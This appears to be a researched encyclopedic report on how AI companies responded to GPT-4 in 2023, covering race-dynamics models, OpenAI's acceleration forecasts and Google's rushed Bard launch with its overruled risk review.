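# Competitive responses to GPT-4 across the AI industry in 2023

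## GPT-4 and the state of the AI industry in early 2023

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released it on 14 March 2023. It beat every earlier general language model on all seven benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Over the rest of that year, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Baidu and many smaller firms released their own models and chatbots. Many of these launches were responses to ChatGPT, a chatbot running on a weaker model that OpenAI had opened to the public about fifteen weeks before GPT-4. The order of events therefore matters a good deal in judging how much GPT-4 added to the existing rush to release models, and whether safety testing suffered as a result.

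### How a language model becomes a chatbot

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word in a sequence and adding it to the sequence, as Meta explained in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta trained the largest version of LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training adjusts a model's parameters (65 billion numbers in that version) to improve its predictions. In the industry, a "frontier model" is one about as capable as the best of its time.

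A model trained only to predict text is not a usable chatbot. It may answer a question or continue with more questions, since both patterns occur in text on the web. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 announcement that the untuned model needs careful prompting even to get it to answer questions. Developers address this with fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model to change its behaviour. For ChatGPT, as OpenAI (2022) described it, human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used those rankings to build a second model, called a reward model, that scores replies roughly as the trainers would, and it adjusted the chatbot over several rounds to produce higher-scoring replies. This method is called reinforcement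 learning from human feedback, and developers use it to teach refusals as well as helpfulness.

Fine-tuning adds little knowledge. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after fine-tuning. A company that already owns a strong base model can therefore make a chatbot without repeating the long and expensive pretraining stage, which partly explains why so many chatbots could follow ChatGPT within months.

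Developers also use red teaming, in which people try to make a model behave badly, for instance by coaxing it into giving instructions for a crime. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century to the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran for the US government. Developers usually report the findings in a model card or system card, a document published with a model that describes its abilities, risks and testing. Model cards date from 2018, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025). A system card also covers the product around the model, including usage rules, access controls and monitoring for abuse. The risks listed in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* include disinformation, cyberattacks and "acceleration", by which OpenAI meant the danger that a release sets off a race that lowers safety standards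 and speeds up AI development.

### From August 2022 to March 2023

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT with a weaker model. ChatGPT opened as a free research preview on 30 November 2022, according to History.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. OpenAI later described GPT-3.5 as a "test run" for the computing system on which it trained GPT-4. No consumer application had grown faster than ChatGPT. It had 100 million monthly users two months after launch, according to *AI Spring?* (2023), a survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI).

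Before GPT-4 was released, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of search, and the company declared a "Code Red" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft, which was investing $10 billion in OpenAI, launched a chatbot inside its search engine Bing, as a limited preview with a waitlist. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model that Microsoft did not name but described as "next-generation" and "more powerful than ChatGPT". On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and began admitting software developers from a waitlist. That afternoon Microsoft confirmed that the Bing preview had been running an early version of GPT-4 all along. GeekWire noted that observers had largely assumed this.

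This blurs the date on which competitors first encountered GPT-4. From 7 February, anyone with access to the Bing preview, including engineers at rival companies, could try an early version of it. Microsoft had also disclosed that a stronger model existed, in a sentence the blogger John Gruber (2023) quoted on the day the preview launched. Until 14 March, outsiders lacked the model's name, test scores, documentation and direct access for developers. That makes 14 March the best available dividing line, though an imperfect one, because a rival that changed its plans in late February after a week with Bing would have been responding to GPT-4 without being sure of it.

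### What GPT-4 could do, and what OpenAI kept back

OpenAI acknowledged that the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could be subtle in casual conversation, but said it showed once a task was complex enough. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 70.7% for the best language model from outside OpenAI. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4 solved 67.0% and GPT-3.5 solved 48.1%. On a simulated American bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 and GPT-3.5 scored 213. OpenAI placed those scores around the 90th and 10th percentiles of test-takers.

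GPT-4 could accept images as well as text, although OpenAI did not release image input to the public at launch. A version with limited access could process about 50 pages of text at once. GPT-4 still invented facts and made reasoning errors.

The bar exam figure was the most widely repeated of these numbers, and it is the weakest. A reanalysis by Martinez, summarised in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys. On the written parts, it fell to the 15th percentile of attorneys. The percentile depends heavily on the comparison group, but the raw gain of 85 points over GPT-3.5 does not. In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz reported in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* that GPT-3.5 got 50.3% of the multiple-choice section right, against 25% for guessing. They predicted that a language model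 would pass the section in the near future, so competitors who followed the research had reason to expect something like GPT-4.

OpenAI said in one sentence of the GPT-4 technical report that it was withholding further details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, training data and training method because of "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of such large models. Stanford HAI picked out that sentence as the clearest sign that leading developers were growing less transparent.

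*Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, argues that nobody can judge GPT-4's bar exam result without knowing whether the questions were in the training data. According to its technical report, OpenAI reran each exam without the questions that the model had seen and kept the lower score, so the study goes too far in saying that OpenAI's documentation doesn't address the point. But outsiders could not repeat that check, because OpenAI kept the training data secret.

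*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the model series, is more favourable, crediting the GPT-4 release with setting a precedent for publishing benchmark scores, safety disclosures and admitted limitations together. Both judgements hold up, because OpenAI was open about how the model behaved but not about how it was built. Rivals therefore knew which scores they had to beat but not how OpenAI had achieved them.

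### Where the rivals stood on 13 March 2023

Google had strong language-model research but had not yet released a chatbot to the public. On six of the seven benchmarks where OpenAI compared GPT-4 with other developers' language models, a Google model had the highest score among those competitors. Fortune (2023) reported that Google's chatbot, Bard, was open only to a small group of hand-picked "trusted testers". Pichai had announced Bard on 6 February in Google's *An important next step on our AI journey*, promising wider release "in the coming weeks". Bard ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, a conversational model that Google had unveiled two years earlier. The smaller version needed less computing power, so Google could serve more users.

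Anthropic, a younger AI company in which Google had recently invested $300 million, had built a chatbot called Claude but had not yet released it to the public. For some months it had been testing Claude in a closed trial with partners including the note-taking company Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo.

Meta had taken a different route, releasing LLaMA on 24 February to approved researchers under a licence that barred commercial use. The full model appeared online within days, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a page from Senator Josh Hawley's office, so in practice anyone could download, run and alter it. A model whose developer allows this on purpose is said to have open weights, the weights being the numbers it learned in training. Meta had no chatbot to compete with ChatGPT. It had been more cautious than Microsoft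 or Google about putting generative AI into products, according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023), and on 27 February its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new product group to change that.

In China, where ChatGPT was not available, the search company Baidu was days away from launching its own chatbot, Ernie Bot. It had said on 7 February that it would finish internal testing in March, according to Reuters' *Baidu to finish testing ChatGPT-style project 'Ernie Bot' in March; stocks rally* (2023). Insiders quoted in Global Times' *China's Baidu plans to launch ChatGPT* (2023) thought the work might have begun in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Baidu told the newspaper that it might start outside testing sooner "to keep up with Google and Microsoft".

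Some smaller firms built their own AI systems, while others paid to use existing ones. The start-up Together had published a chatbot with its code, weights and training data. Snap and Quizlet had products running on ChatGPT, through a service that OpenAI opened to developers at the start of March. Investors were funding more of both. In what Stanford HAI reported as a "gold rush", the start-up Adept raised $350 million and Character AI raised $200 million.

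### Early and later responses

In this report, an early response is a product or project that a company had announced or started before GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023, and a later response is one that a company began, or gave a new target, after that date. Bard, Claude, LLaMA and Ernie Bot were all early responses, regardless of when the public could first use them.

Several competing AI products released or announced within a week of GPT-4 in March 2023 were under way before it came out, since building and testing a language model takes longer than that. Anthropic released Claude on the same day as GPT-4, but Claude had already been with trial partners for months. Google announced AI features for its email and document software that day too, as GeekWire reported. In the same week, Google offered developers access to its PaLM model, and Tsinghua University in Beijing launched ChatGLM, a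 chatbot for Chinese and English. Google opened a public waitlist for Bard a week after GPT-4's release. It had promised Bard's wider release six weeks earlier.

ChatGPT prompted all of these launches, because its success had shown every company at once that the public wanted chatbots. The competition may have begun even earlier, since OpenAI rushed ChatGPT's release because of Anthropic, according to some reports.

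GPT-4 could still have had a small effect on an early response, since a company with a nearly finished product can bring the launch forward, drop a planned round of testing or widen access sooner than it meant to. Anthropic may have chosen 14 March for Claude's launch in reaction to GPT-4, or the date may have been a coincidence; Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) gives no reason for the date and does not mention GPT-4. Conversely, a chatbot that a company began in May 2023 counts as a later response, but its managers may have been thinking of ChatGPT's 100 million users and hardly at all of GPT-4's exam scores. Timing can rule out GPT-4 as the reason a project started, but showing that it was the reason requires further evidence, such as a participant's account or an internal document that names GPT-4 as the target, or a plan that visibly changed after the release.

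### Two things a race could shorten

Claims that competition "sped up" AI releases conflate two intervals, preparation time and the testing window. Preparation time runs from a company's decision to build a product to its public release. The 100 days that Google gave its team to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Quartz, were preparation time. The testing window, when the developer can test and correct the finished model, runs from the end of the model's main training to its public release. For GPT-4 it lasted about seven months, from August 2022 to March 2023, or between five and six and a half months if counted only until Bing's first users got an early version.

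Product preparation and testing after training both end at release but start at different points, so one can be short while the other is long. Google based Bard on a model family it had shown to the public two years earlier. A 100-day project to build a product on such a model is rushed, but the engineers may have studied the model for a long time. A company could also spend a year preparing a product, finish training late and test for three weeks. Only the second case shortens the testing window, which bears most directly on safety.

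Even a long window shows only how much time a developer had. OpenAI kept changing GPT-4 throughout those seven months. It had tested similar versions earlier, but it ran its internal adversarial tests of the launch version on 10 March, four days before release.

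## What race models and OpenAI's forecasters predicted

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI considered how the model would affect its competitors. In section 2.12 of the GPT-4 system card, the company discussed "acceleration risk", which covered lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms, and faster AI development.

OpenAI's 2018 charter, which the GPT-4 system card quoted, had already warned of a late-stage race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a safety-minded project came close to building such a system first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. The charter said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so the promise did little to restrain a chatbot release in March 2023.

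### The forecasting exercise

OpenAI recruited forecasters, judging their expertise by their track records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the GPT-4 release, such as to its timing, publicity or commercialisation, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration. OpenAI named two of them, which were delaying the release by a further six months, until mid-September 2023, and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. It reported no finding about commercialisation.

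OpenAI separately evaluated GPT-4's effect on international stability. It concluded that the model's main international effect would be to increase demand for competing products in other countries. It also listed conditions that could intensify a race, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, know-how passing between scientists and existing export control agreements.

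OpenAI called its forecasting approach experimental and published one paragraph on the forecasts and one on the international evaluation. It credited four people with the forecasting work but did not disclose how many forecasters took part, what exactly it asked them, what probabilities they gave or how it would judge their accuracy. Readers can't tell whether the forecasters thought a six-month delay would cut the chance of a hurried rival launch by two percentage points or by forty. The forecast about delay also can't be scored directly, because OpenAI did not delay. But to predict that waiting would reduce acceleration, the forecasters needed some expectation of what would happen without a delay. If OpenAI published that expectation, outsiders could compare it with what happened.

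It is also unclear when OpenAI ran the exercise. Microsoft had been running an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing preview since 7 February, and delaying the March release would not by itself have withdrawn it. If the forecasters did not know about the Bing version, they may have overestimated how much a delay could prevent.

Online commentators objected that OpenAI had asked how to reduce the risk, learned that waiting would help, and released the model anyway. On publicity, OpenAI wrote in its system card that recent launches had shown the limits of keeping quiet, especially when a product offers new abilities that people can easily try. It did not name those launches, but ChatGPT, which it had introduced as a research preview, fits the description.

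OpenAI gave no such answer about the six-month delay. It wrote that acceleration risk was one of the reasons it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before launch. Some readers quoted a version of the card that says eight months, and the period from August 2022 to the release was about seven. Much of the pre-launch work would have been necessary even without competitors, so OpenAI's statement does not show how long, if at all, it waited because of competition.

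OpenAI did have a general argument against waiting, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set out in a February 2023 essay. In the essay, which the blog Astral Codex Ten quoted and discussed in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, OpenAI argued that releasing weaker systems first lets developers learn from real use and gives the public and governments time to adjust. On this view, delay also carries a safety risk, because people would meet a more powerful system later and more abruptly. In the week of GPT-4's release, Altman added that other developers would not adopt some of OpenAI's safety limits and that society had limited time to work out how to respond (Fortune, 2023), though he was apparently not defending the release date.

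A careful company gains less by waiting if less careful rivals are coming anyway. That may be why OpenAI, when it later said that some systems might need more than six months of safety work, also called for governance to stop companies cutting corners to get ahead. Neither argument is evidence that the forecasters were wrong about acceleration. At most, they are reasons OpenAI might have accepted some acceleration in return for something else.

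### How a narrow lead lowers safety

For background on acceleration risk, OpenAI referred readers of the card to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short theoretical paper from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The paper models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

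The winner's safety level is its probability of success. At a safety level of 0.4, the AI has a 40% chance of working as intended and a 60% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or "enmity", measures how much the team dislikes a rival's victory. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

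Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could overtake by dropping its own to just below 0.4. It would do so, because overtaking would give it an expected value of almost 0.4, while letting the leader win would give it 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3.

If the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, the follower no longer gains by undercutting it. To win, the follower would have to drop its own safety to just below 0.2, for an expected value of almost 0.2, while letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2. Being any safer would give the follower a reason to undercut the leader, and the leader gains nothing by being less safe, so it stays at 0.4 and wins the race with a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

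In general, a leader ahead by *d* chooses a safety of *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. Halving the lead to 0.1 gives a safety of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. Keeping the original lead of 0.2 but lowering the enmity *e* to 0.25 raises safety to 0.8. In each case the follower affects the outcome without building anything, because the leader has to guard against what the follower could do.

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which teams know different amounts about each other. They assumed that each team's capability is a random value between zero and a maximum. With the maximum at 1 and enmity at 0.5, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

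| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---:|---:|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in both columns. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a definite reason to cut precautions. Without that knowledge, it has to weigh a small gain in its chance of winning against extra danger every time it wins. With five ignorant teams, each expects to win only one race in five, so extra danger lowers its expected payoff less and it takes more risks. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in this example, but greater enmity can reverse that order.

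*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) also links the number of competitors to speed, showing that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed.

The race model predicts more danger when teams know where they stand, and OpenAI told rivals more about that by publishing GPT-4's test scores. But the scores also showed a wide lead over other developers' language models, and a leader that far ahead has room to be careful. The danger should rise as others catch up, and GPT-4's release could help them do so by giving them a clear target.

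### When the market rewards safety

Companies in many industries compete fiercely without abandoning safety. A drug company profits from reaching the market early, for example, but it still has to run trials. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that this is because older industries have raised the "bottom" in a race to the bottom. Regulators block some unsafe products, courts make companies pay for harm, and customers avoid companies with bad records. A company can lose business by cutting precautions where customers can judge safety and care about it.

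Askell and colleagues argued that these pressures are all weaker in AI. Customers can't easily inspect a complex model, and even its developers may be unable to measure how dangerous it is. Little regulation was aimed at AI when they wrote. AI may also harm people who never bought the product, or cause more harm than the company can pay for. Microsoft had similarly called for regulation of facial recognition because companies might not recover the cost of preventing misuse.

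This argument implies that a chatbot developer hurried by competition has more reason to keep testing for invented facts than for help with disinformation. Invented facts embarrass the developer in front of its own customers, while disinformation mostly harms other people, who may never find out which model produced it.

How much a company gains by hurrying depends on how much being first helps, and Askell and colleagues did not assume that it always does. Companies that enter a market later can build on the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for clearer rules. Both effects were visible in early 2023, when ChatGPT had gained a huge audience by being early and competitors could see from it what to build.

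Companies may also race indefinitely to stay ahead, with no finish line. Askell and colleagues noted that in such a race, too, a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed when its lead is large. This point comes from economists' work on competition in research and development, but it agrees with the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Askell and colleagues concluded that AI companies may face a collective action problem, where all would prefer careful development but each has a reason to cut corners if it expects the others to. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, would gain a lot from mutual restraint and would lose a lot if everybody cut corners. It also helps if a careful company loses little when others cut corners, and if cutting corners brings little advantage. OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4's training was unhelpful by that standard, since it gave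 competitors less evidence of how carefully the company was working. Askell and colleagues treated companies as purely profit-seeking for much of the argument, but they considered this a worst case and not a realistic assumption.

### When rivals have reason to slow down

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a constant rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster, which stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

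The results depend on how large this risk is. If it is low, the only stable outcome is for both firms to race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and a leading firm will stop some distance beyond the safety research and wait. In between, either racing or restraint can be stable, because each firm does better by doing what it expects its rival to do.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and with safety research, and that their profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced but by 5% if both kept pace with safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's equations, the firms then do better if both keep pace than if both race once the effective risk of disaster exceeds 5% a year, which is the growth they give up. They may still race when the risk is higher than that, because each also has to consider what the other will do.

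*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that the size of a catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. Every player suffers the same loss if the catastrophe happens, so the loss cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. The conclusions differ depending on whether one firm's restraint makes everybody safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it can, because the rival also wants to avoid disaster and may slow down in response. If the rival will go ahead regardless, restraint reduces the risk much less.

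*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries competing to build superintelligence. It reproduces two outcomes of the Armstrong model and adds two new ones. In one of the new outcomes, the front-runner pauses for fear of a catastrophe while the laggard still sees more to gain from catching up.

Fudenberg and Koh also reached a different conclusion about secrecy from Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing a rival's capability gave firms a reason to take risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. When firms can react to each other, knowing a rival's capability lets them detect when it abandons restraint, so both results can be right about different situations.

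The months between the end of GPT-4's training and its first public use gave OpenAI time to test the model and kept competitors from knowing how far ahead OpenAI was. A longer testing window is good for a model's safety, but it may make mutual restraint harder to maintain if the developer keeps the model secret throughout.

### What the evidence from 2023 could confirm

OpenAI's forecasters implied that releasing GPT-4 in March would produce more acceleration than releasing it in September. The two dates can't be compared directly because the September release never happened. But if the forecasters were right, some rivals should have started projects or moved launches forward after 14 March, and their managers or internal documents should mention GPT-4. The international evaluation is easier to test in one respect, since the main effect it predicted was demand for competing products abroad,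 although ChatGPT could have created the same demand.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula is about the leader of a race, in this case OpenAI. It implies that OpenAI could test at length while GPT-4 was well ahead, but would come under more pressure as other models approached its scores. A sharp cut in testing while OpenAI's lead was still wide would count against the formula, though it would fit a looser claim that competition is bad for safety.

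*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the most relevant evidence on the companies trailing OpenAI, reports that participants in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they adjusted to their opponent's earlier choices. If companies behave the same way, those trailing OpenAI should have shortened their testing windows more than OpenAI did, and a visible shortcut by one company should have encouraged others. The evidence is limited because participants in a game, unlike companies, have no legal department and no established products to protect.

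If Askell and colleagues are right, companies could spend as much time on testing as before but shift it toward failures that customers notice. Release dates alone would not show this, so checking it requires the companies' test reports. To apply Fudenberg and Koh's model, one would look for a company that held back a finished AI system, since it may have thought the shared risk was high. A general rush to release would suggest that managers saw little chance of a disaster that would end their own profits. In the model, managers do not consider harm to the public unless it also hurts the firm.

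All of these predictions are rougher than the equations suggest. In 2023 several companies sold competing chatbots at the same time and could correct many faults after release, whereas the 2013 model assumes a race with one winner and one possible disaster. The 60% and 80% in the worked example illustrate how a shrinking lead affects safety and are not estimates of the danger from GPT-4. The followers' safety also matters more in a real market than in the model, because their products reach users too. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that their model left out teams' uncertainty about their rivals, different levels of enmity between teams and the gradual course of a race.

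Treating safety purely as a cost is another simplification, since some safety work, such as fine-tuning with human feedback, also improves the product. Askell and colleagues allowed for this by assuming only that money spent on responsible development adds less speed than the same money spent elsewhere. Red teaming in the last weeks before a launch probably fits that assumption better than fine-tuning does.

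The models' largest omission for judging GPT-4 is that companies had to discover there was a market. Armstrong and colleagues fixed the value of winning at 1, and their teams know from the start that the prize is worth having. Real companies learned that from ChatGPT, while GPT-4 mostly changed their estimate of how far behind they were. The models can't be used to tell which of these discoveries made a company hurry.

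## Google's launch of Bard

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Google had started work on the chatbot about 100 days earlier because of ChatGPT, so GPT-4 was a very small part of the reason for its hurry. Employees described the hurry to reporters and leaked messages and recordings, and executives later testified in court about why Google had waited so long.

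### The code red and the 100-day project

Google's management declared a "code red" within three weeks of ChatGPT's release. The New York Times broke the news, and *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) summarised it on 21 December. One Google executive told the newspaper that responding to competition from ChatGPT and similar chatbots was make or break for the company. Chatbots threatened Google's search business because a person who gets a full answer from one has less reason to look at a page of links or the advertisements Google sells beside them.

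Pichai sped up AI development so that Google could unveil at least 20 AI products in 2023, according to Engadget's *Google's experimental ChatGPT rivals include a search bot*. The chatbot was the most urgent. Google put Sissie Hsiao, a vice-president, in charge of building it, gave the team 100 days and conscripted roughly 100 people to do the work, according to a March 2025 WIRED article based on interviews with Hsiao and more than 50 current and former employees. Hsiao told WIRED that Google had asked for "quality over speed, but fast", and also compared the job to "sprinting a marathon", Quartz reported.

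While Google was still developing its response to ChatGPT, CNBC reported that managers had told the team behind LaMDA, Google's conversational model, to prioritize a ChatGPT competitor over every other project and had warned them not to attend unrelated meetings. Employees were already testing a chatbot called Apprentice Bard. It could discuss recent events, which ChatGPT could not because it had little information about anything after 2021. Asked whether Google would make another round of layoffs, Apprentice Bard replied that this was unlikely in 2023.

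Other employees were testing a search page that replaced the "I'm Feeling Lucky" button with five suggested questions, and Google's cloud division had its own project, Atlas. Outsiders could not tell which of these responses to ChatGPT would reach the public. Jeff Dean, Google's AI chief, told staff at a company-wide meeting that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Engadget's explanation was that a wrong answer does more damage when it comes from a company as well known as Google.

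### Why Google had the technology but no chatbot

Google showed LaMDA to the public in 2021, and its reason for then withholding the model became a point of dispute in an antitrust trial. In October 2023 Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of Google's search business, testified that the company had not thought it responsible to release such technology to users "because of concerns about factuality and toxicity". Google had continued to develop it gradually in private.

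The US Department of Justice argued that Google had held its chatbots back for fear of losing its monopoly in search, Alba and Nylen (2023) reported in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*. As evidence, the department cited how quickly Google released AI tools once Microsoft had entered the race. The government had to show some harm to consumers, and deliberately delaying progress would count. A similar argument had worked in the case that broke up AT&T in the 1980s.

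Raghavan testified under oath, which makes his account better evidence than an anonymous quotation, but both sides were trying to win a case. Google had reason to present the delay as caution, and the government had reason to present it as greed. Both sides agreed that Google had the talent and the technology before ChatGPT came out.

ChatGPT was enough to prompt Google's code red, which was in the news on 21 December 2022, before Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January and well before the new Bing appeared in February. The Justice Department was therefore also wrong about the timing when it argued that Google hesitated until Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and plans for Bing became public, and only then declared the code red.

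If doubts about accuracy and toxicity were good reasons to keep a chatbot from the public in November 2022, as Raghavan's explanation implies, then by March 2023 Google had either fixed those problems or decided to tolerate more of them. The company did some work on them, as the testing described below shows, but the evidence from inside Google points mostly to a greater tolerance for faults. ChatGPT's release had made waiting much more damaging to Google without making LaMDA any safer.

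### The announcement and the telescope

In early February, Pichai promised investors that Google would release its latest AI to the public "very soon". According to *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023), Google announced Bard the following Monday, 6 February. Microsoft held its Bing event the next day. Google had made sure to announce first, though it had much less to show, since only its selected "trusted testers" could use Bard.

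Pichai promised in the announcement that outside feedback and internal testing would make Bard's answers meet "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information". As an example of what Bard could do, Google suggested asking it to explain discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old, and its promotional material showed Bard doing so. In that demonstration, Bard wrongly credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which astronomers had taken with another telescope in 2004.

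Fortune (2023) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, temporarily lost $100 billion in market value. Hsiao later called the error "an innocent mistake". It reveals more about the launch than about the model's safety, since ChatGPT and every other chatbot of the time also made things up. Google had chosen the example itself and had the answer in front of it, yet nobody caught a mistake that a quick search would have exposed, even in a week when investors were watching closely.

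The error probably doesn't account for the whole fall. On 8 February Google held an event in Paris that employees thought went badly. A few of them discussed it the next day in a chat that the Department of Justice (2023) later used as an exhibit in an antitrust case. One wrote that the shares were continuing to plunge, and another that the presentation had not inspired confidence. The second also asked why the event was in Paris. Google had planned it as an anniversary celebration for its arts and culture project. According to one of the employees, Raghavan decided about a month beforehand to make it about AI instead. Google then dropped that idea and later returned to it, for reasons the employee didn't know.

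The chat is office gossip, and some of it is speculation about executives' ambitions, but it fits what others were saying that week. A Google employee working on AI told Fortune (2023) that the company had accelerated its AI projects and was "trying to respond super quickly". According to a CNBC report relayed by Android Authority, another employee addressed Pichai directly on an internal message board, calling the Bard launch and the company's recent layoffs "rushed, botched, and myopic". These comments came more than a month before GPT-4 was released.

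### Five weeks of testing by staff

Google began company-wide testing of Bard in the week after the announcement. In a memo on Wednesday 15 February, which Business Insider obtained, Pichai asked all employees to spend two to four hours that week helping to improve the chatbot. Many were reluctant because Google had just laid off a large number of their colleagues. In *Leaked messages show Googlers are taking out their frustrations over layoffs*, Maxwell and Langley (2023) found staff complaining that the request came when they were already under extra stress.

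That month, an employee wrote in an internal message, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Almost 7,000 people saw the message and many of them agreed, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. Another employee called the chatbot a pathological liar.

Pichai and Jack Krawczyk, the product lead for Bard, answered employees' questions at a company-wide meeting on 2 March. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reported the contents of a recording that CNBC obtained. One employee pointed out that language models are good at producing human-sounding text but bad at making sure it is true, and asked why Google would apply them to search first. Krawczyk replied that Bard was "not search" but a creative companion, then admitted that Google couldn't stop people from using it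 like search. Another employee described the first public demonstration as demoralising. Krawczyk answered that Bard "has not launched" and that Google was still testing it. When a third complained of a "knee-jerk reaction without a strategy", Pichai disagreed and said Google had been working on AI for a long time.

By the time Bard opened to the public, about 80,000 Google employees had tried it and the company had invited 10,000 trusted testers from outside, according to a memo by Pichai quoted in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023). Pichai had asked employees to spend two to four hours on Bard. If all 80,000 had done so, the total would have been 160,000 to 320,000 hours, but the actual total is unknown and may have been far lower.

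Google had many volunteer testers but only 34 days between Pichai's request and the public opening to collect their complaints, decide which mattered and change the chatbot. Volunteers are good at finding faults that ordinary users would run into, such as invented facts, but they are less likely to find problems a specialist would look for, such as whether the model treats different groups of people differently across thousands of similar questions. Google had a dedicated team for that kind of testing.

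### How Google reviewed Bard's safety

Google's responsible innovation team checked whether new products complied with the AI principles the company had adopted in 2018. The team normally spent months independently testing an AI system for bias and other faults before its launch. WIRED reported that Google cut this review short for Bard.

An April 2023 Bloomberg investigation described the pressure on Google's reviewers. Google had told employees who worked on the safety and ethics of new products to stand aside while colleagues developed AI tools, according to a summary in Futurism's *AI ethics has taken a back seat*. Two employees said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except in sensitive areas such as biometrics. If so, a product team in a hurry could do less reviewing without breaking any rule.

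Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on AI governance, told colleagues at a meeting that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Google scored its products on "fairness", its term for the absence of bias. Gennai said that upcoming AI products might launch with a score of "80, 85 percent, or something" and would not have to reach 99 percent.

Gennai's remark is the clearest evidence that Google lowered a safety standard to move faster, because the person responsible for the standard was telling reviewers that a lower score might be enough. Most complaints about Bard were about its quality, which could be due to immature technology. However, Gennai was talking about upcoming products in general, and a fairness score of 80 percent doesn't mean that one answer in five is biased. Without knowing how Google calculated the score, outsiders can't tell how much worse a product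 at 80 percent would treat anyone.

In March, Gennai's team submitted its risk assessment of Bard. The reviewers concluded that the chatbot was not ready, because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled them, and Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards.

Gennai gave Bloomberg a different account, saying that senior leaders from several parts of the company had also taken part in the decision, according to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”*. The group had judged it appropriate to go ahead with a "limited experimental launch with continuing pre-training, enhanced guardrails, and appropriate disclaimers". Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel added that the company was still investing in the teams that applied its AI principles.

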